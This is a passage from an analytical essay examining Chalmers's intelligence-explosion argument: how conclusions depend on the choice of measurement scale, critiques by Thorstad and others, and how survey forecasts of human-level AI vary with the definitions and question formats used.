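If AI++ means 100 times a person's score, the seventh generation reaches it on the original scale. On the logarithmic scale, the same machines make ever smaller percentage gains and take 658 generations to reach 200, which is 100 times the person's score of 2. Using differences instead of ratios doesn't avoid the problem, because a score that rises by 100 each generation on the original scale rises by less and less on the logarithmic one.

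Chalmers responds by restricting the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence well enough. That would rule out a scale on which a person scores barely higher than a mouse. But few people have a firm view on whether Einstein was twice as intelligent as an average person or 10% more intelligent, so intuition seems too vague for us to choose between a measure and its logarithm.

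A parallel argument about speed avoids this difficulty because speed has a natural unit and a true zero. If machines design their own processors and need two years of their own working time to double their speed, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year and the third six months. The whole series would take four years. Physical limits would stop the process before speed became infinite, but everyone can agree on what is growing. Chalmers doesn't count greater speed as greater intelligence, but he thinks the two explosions would work well together.

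### The explosion without intelligence

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It replaces intelligence with two specific capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, which means that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it again. H is a capacity that we care about and that rises with G. The argument then needs these premises:

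- We can create systems with more G than we have.
- Among the systems that follow, increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G.
- A large enough increase in G always produces an increase in H.

If all three are true and nothing stops the process, G will explode and H will explode with it.

His example uses programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. Suppose we measure programming ability by the largest job a system can reliably finish, in days of a skilled programmer's work. People score 10 and can build a system that scores 12. If the second premise holds, that system can build one that scores at least 12 × 12/10 = 14.4, and the thirteenth generation scores at least 107. Suppose also that every system of this type with a score above 100 can solve a certain set of logic problems that the best human logicians cannot.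 Thirteen generations would then be enough to produce superhuman reasoning of that kind, without anyone measuring the systems' intelligence.

The second premise still depends on the scale. Under Chalmers's formal definition, a number measures a capacity if it puts systems in the right order, and he adds only that one might also require its size to mean something. But he defines self-amplification by comparing ratios. On a logarithmic scale, the scores of 10, 12 and 14.4 become 1, 1.079 and 1.158, and the third would have to be at least 1.165 to match the ratio between the first two. The premise fails on this scale, even though the thirteenth generation can still solve the logic problems.

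The conclusion about the logic problems needs less than the premise provides, because the systems only have to keep improving until one of them reaches the level at which it can solve the problems. Whether they do so doesn't depend on how the scale is numbered. Chalmers likewise notes that G only needs to amplify itself for enough generations to reach the level in question.

### What someone would have to show

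The first premise of this version is already true for some programming jobs. The most doubtful claim is that better programmers build proportionately better programmers over many generations, and current evidence only partly addresses it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. That share measures how much work the staff hand over, not how much better the next model is as a result. The paper also notes that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

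*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a comparison more relevant to the argument. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic's researchers also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, though the paper considers this a likely overestimate. These figures suggest that models are getting better at a skill useful for building AI, but they don't show whether the systems they help build improve in proportion. Researchers could test this more directly by giving several generations of models the same computing budget and the same small model to improve, then comparing the results.

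The link between G and H also needs evidence. A general factor among people, or among the AI models tested so far, doesn't guarantee that programming and reasoning will rise together in machines that other machines have designed. Chalmers calls this a substantive open question. He points out that the link has to hold for only one type of system that we could build, and that the main line of machines need not have H if better programmers can build separate systems with more of it. He finds an explosion in the ability to do science more plausible than one in the capacity to be happy.

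After hearing Chalmers present the argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article for the IEET, a technology think tank, that G was an unspecified quantity connected to unspecified capacities by an unspecified function. Chalmers kept the argument general on purpose, so that readers could supply whatever capacities they think are suitable. But Pigliucci is right that the result is a template, and no one can derive a prediction from it until someone names G and H and shows that they meet the conditions.

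### Is the growth real or a product of the scale?

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts general intelligence for the sake of argument and attacks the assumptions about growth. He begins by separating two meanings of "accelerating". A quantity that doubles every two years adds more each time, but its percentage growth is constant, so it accelerates only in absolute terms. At 2% growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and would become infinite at 18 months.

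Thorstad argues that recent progress gives no support for such growth, because enormous increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent. He reasonably asks anyone who makes such a claim to explain what they mean by "intelligent", and why that kind of intelligence should bring a proportionate ability to design AI.

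But his own evidence also depends on a scale. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess ratings and several other measures. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether chess programs improved slowly or explosively depends on whether we treat the rating or the odds as the real measure of chess ability.

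Thorstad invites defenders of the hypothesis to supply a metric that shows consistent exponential growth, and METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate. It doesn't settle the matter, because exponential growth in the horizon is only linear growth in its logarithm, which may be the better measure of capability. Choosing a convenient scale can't show that intelligence is exploding or that it isn't.

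Thorstad's objection that good ideas become harder to find is less vulnerable to this reply, because it concerns things we can count. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry's research productivity, measured as percentage growth per unit of research, fell by a factor of 18 while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling. The number of transistors that each researcher added rose enormously over the same period. Both measures have a clear meaning, but Thorstad uses the right one, because Chalmers's argument is about proportionate growth. If improving AI becomes harder at a similar rate, a machine would have to be a much better designer than its creator just to achieve the same percentage gain.

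Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is that a small difference in design ability, such as Turing's advantage over an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but were much worse at designing computers, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence. It isn't clear that the difference in design ability was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything. These criticisms are convincing. The example also can't support a claim about proportions, because it gives no units for "small" and "large".

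In a commentary on Chalmers's paper, the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements would reach a limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his definitions exclude this, since each step is at least δ. The reply is logically correct, but Chalmers must then show that steps of that size will continue, and the size of a step depends on the scale.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so an explosion on it would still matter a great deal. This reply is good and works even better for the version with G and H, because readers can choose an H that matters to them.

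He also passed on a parody from a teacher at one of his talks. A "superteacher" is better than every existing teacher at teaching, including teaching teachers, so a superteacher could train even better ones and cause a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't seem to produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains limit what any pupil can learn. The same form of argument therefore fails for teaching, so the argument for an AI explosion needs evidence that designing AI is different. Chalmers regretted that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thinks the success of his argument may depend on it.

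### How the date depends on the definition

Some forecasters predict when the intelligence explosion itself will happen. A November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it in 2027, judging by the update's title as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). More often, forecasters predict when machines will reach a particular level of intelligence.

A prediction of this kind is easy to score when machines are nowhere near the predicted level, but much harder when they are close. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and was wrong on any definition. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Readers who accept the argument in *Nature* that language models already have human-level intelligence will think human-level AI took about 16 years, while those who side with Marcus will think it hasn't arrived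 yet.

Surveys show how much the date can depend on wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. They asked about two events:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers.

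For both questions, respondents were asked to think about what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three pairs of a year and a probability, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. These years are often reported as medians, though they aren't the middle respondent's answers.

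An occupation seems to be either one complex task or a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. However, the survey's forecast for full automation was 69 years later than its forecast for HLMI. The two previous surveys in the series, in 2016 and 2022, also found gaps of more than 60 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering about full automation, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a surgeon may remind people of physical work that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. If so, respondents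 were picturing different sets of tasks when they answered the two questions, even though the wording of both covers everything.

Even with the same definition, the question format affects forecasts. The average forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years among respondents who named the year for a given probability, and after 34 years among those who gave the probability for a given year.

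The next survey in the series found the same pattern. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. Among the 1,580 respondents, the forecast date for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the date for full automation to 2098, narrowing the gap to 56 years. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

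AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people cite the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) far more often than the dates for full automation, and it combines the two into one estimate. Using a single estimate prevents anyone from picking the date they prefer. But if the two sets of answers concern different events, the combined date doesn't describe either one.

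The label can also mislead, because an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom used it for a lower bar. In their questionnaire, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a machine only has to match a typical human in most professions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, wrongly attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition to the AI Impacts result, which makes a gap between two nearly identical bars look like one between a low bar and a high bar.

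The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions. Its definition of AGI requires a machine to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute published the results from April and May 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

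| Forecast | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, as above | 2042 |
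| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation, as above | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

Harder bars don't always have later forecast dates. Müller and Bostrom's bar is the lowest, but their respondents answered more than a decade ago, when progress was slower. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI includes physical work and the institute's definition doesn't, yet the date for HLMI is earlier. Differences in who was asked and how they understood the question evidently matter as much as the definitions.

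The last two dates also assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate of the chance of this is 80%. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the date with an unconditional 50% chance comes after 2050.

Letting a panel decide whether AGI exists avoids the need for a perfect test, but it changes what the forecast means. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a correction to one of the panel's earlier results. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The institute had first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two can differ greatly, because someone who is certain that exactly 23 of 100 panellists will choose "rapid" also expects the other 77 to reject it.

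The forecasting website Metaculus instead defines AGI by lists of tests. The weaker version requires a single system to pass tests that include scoring at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, and learning to explore all of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play. The stronger version includes a two-hour Turing test and assembling a complicated model car. People can check whether a system passes these tests without agreeing on what intelligence is, though they can still reasonably deny that a system that passes is generally intelligent.

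### Forecasts of named capabilities

Forecasters can predict a specific capability without deciding what level of intelligence it represents. Besides their two general questions, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. They expected it to take 17 years before AI could wire a new house and 22 before it could produce theorems publishable in top mathematics journals.

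Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than the general ones. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both moved one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. This is partly because a distant date can move earlier by more years. But the difference also suggests that respondents had a firmer idea of what they were predicting when the question named a task.

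We can also learn from such forecasts when they turn out wrong. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted in 2020 that computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and predicted that they would do the same at proving theorems by 2030. Mathematicians took this for a joke, since it was based on two data points. Google DeepMind's systems then scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, a silver-medal standard, and 35 in 2025, a gold. Szegedy's date now looks conservative, according to the paper.

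His forecast is still less exact than it looks. Chess players can be compared by their games and ratings, but "surpassing humans at proving theorems" could mean beating olympiad contestants, solving more research problems than a typical mathematician, or solving problems that no human has been able to solve. Naming a capability narrows the disagreement, but a forecaster still has to say which humans and which theorems.

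Forecasts of the time horizon are more specific, giving a task length, a success rate and a date. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fitted a trend to models released before coding agents became common, then checked it against eight later ones. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, typically 3.6 times as long. If the more recent trend continues, agents will complete half of the benchmark tasks that take a skilled person a working week by about December 2026. The paper adds that finishing such a task doesn't mean anyone can reliably deploy and maintain the resulting software.

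The forecasts most relevant to an intelligence explosion concern AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Observers could check that prediction fairly well if Clark specified how much human help would disqualify the system. But the prediction could come true without an explosion, because the successor might not be much better than the system that built it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a forecast that comes closer to testing for an explosion. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8% to 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing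 power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple by 2029.

Each of these precise forecasts covers only what it names. Someone who learns that AI will build a payment website by 2028 can't infer whether it will be able to run the company that uses the site. Developers may also train a system specifically for the named task, as they have done for benchmarks, and meet the target without the wider ability it seemed to indicate. A general forecast, such as one for HLMI, tries to cover everything, including tasks that nobody thought to list, and people need that breadth for some decisions. A government planning for mass unemployment would learn little from a forecast of when AI will be able to fold laundry. Forecasts for the occupations that employ the most people would be more useful, because they are broad enough to guide policy and specific enough to check.
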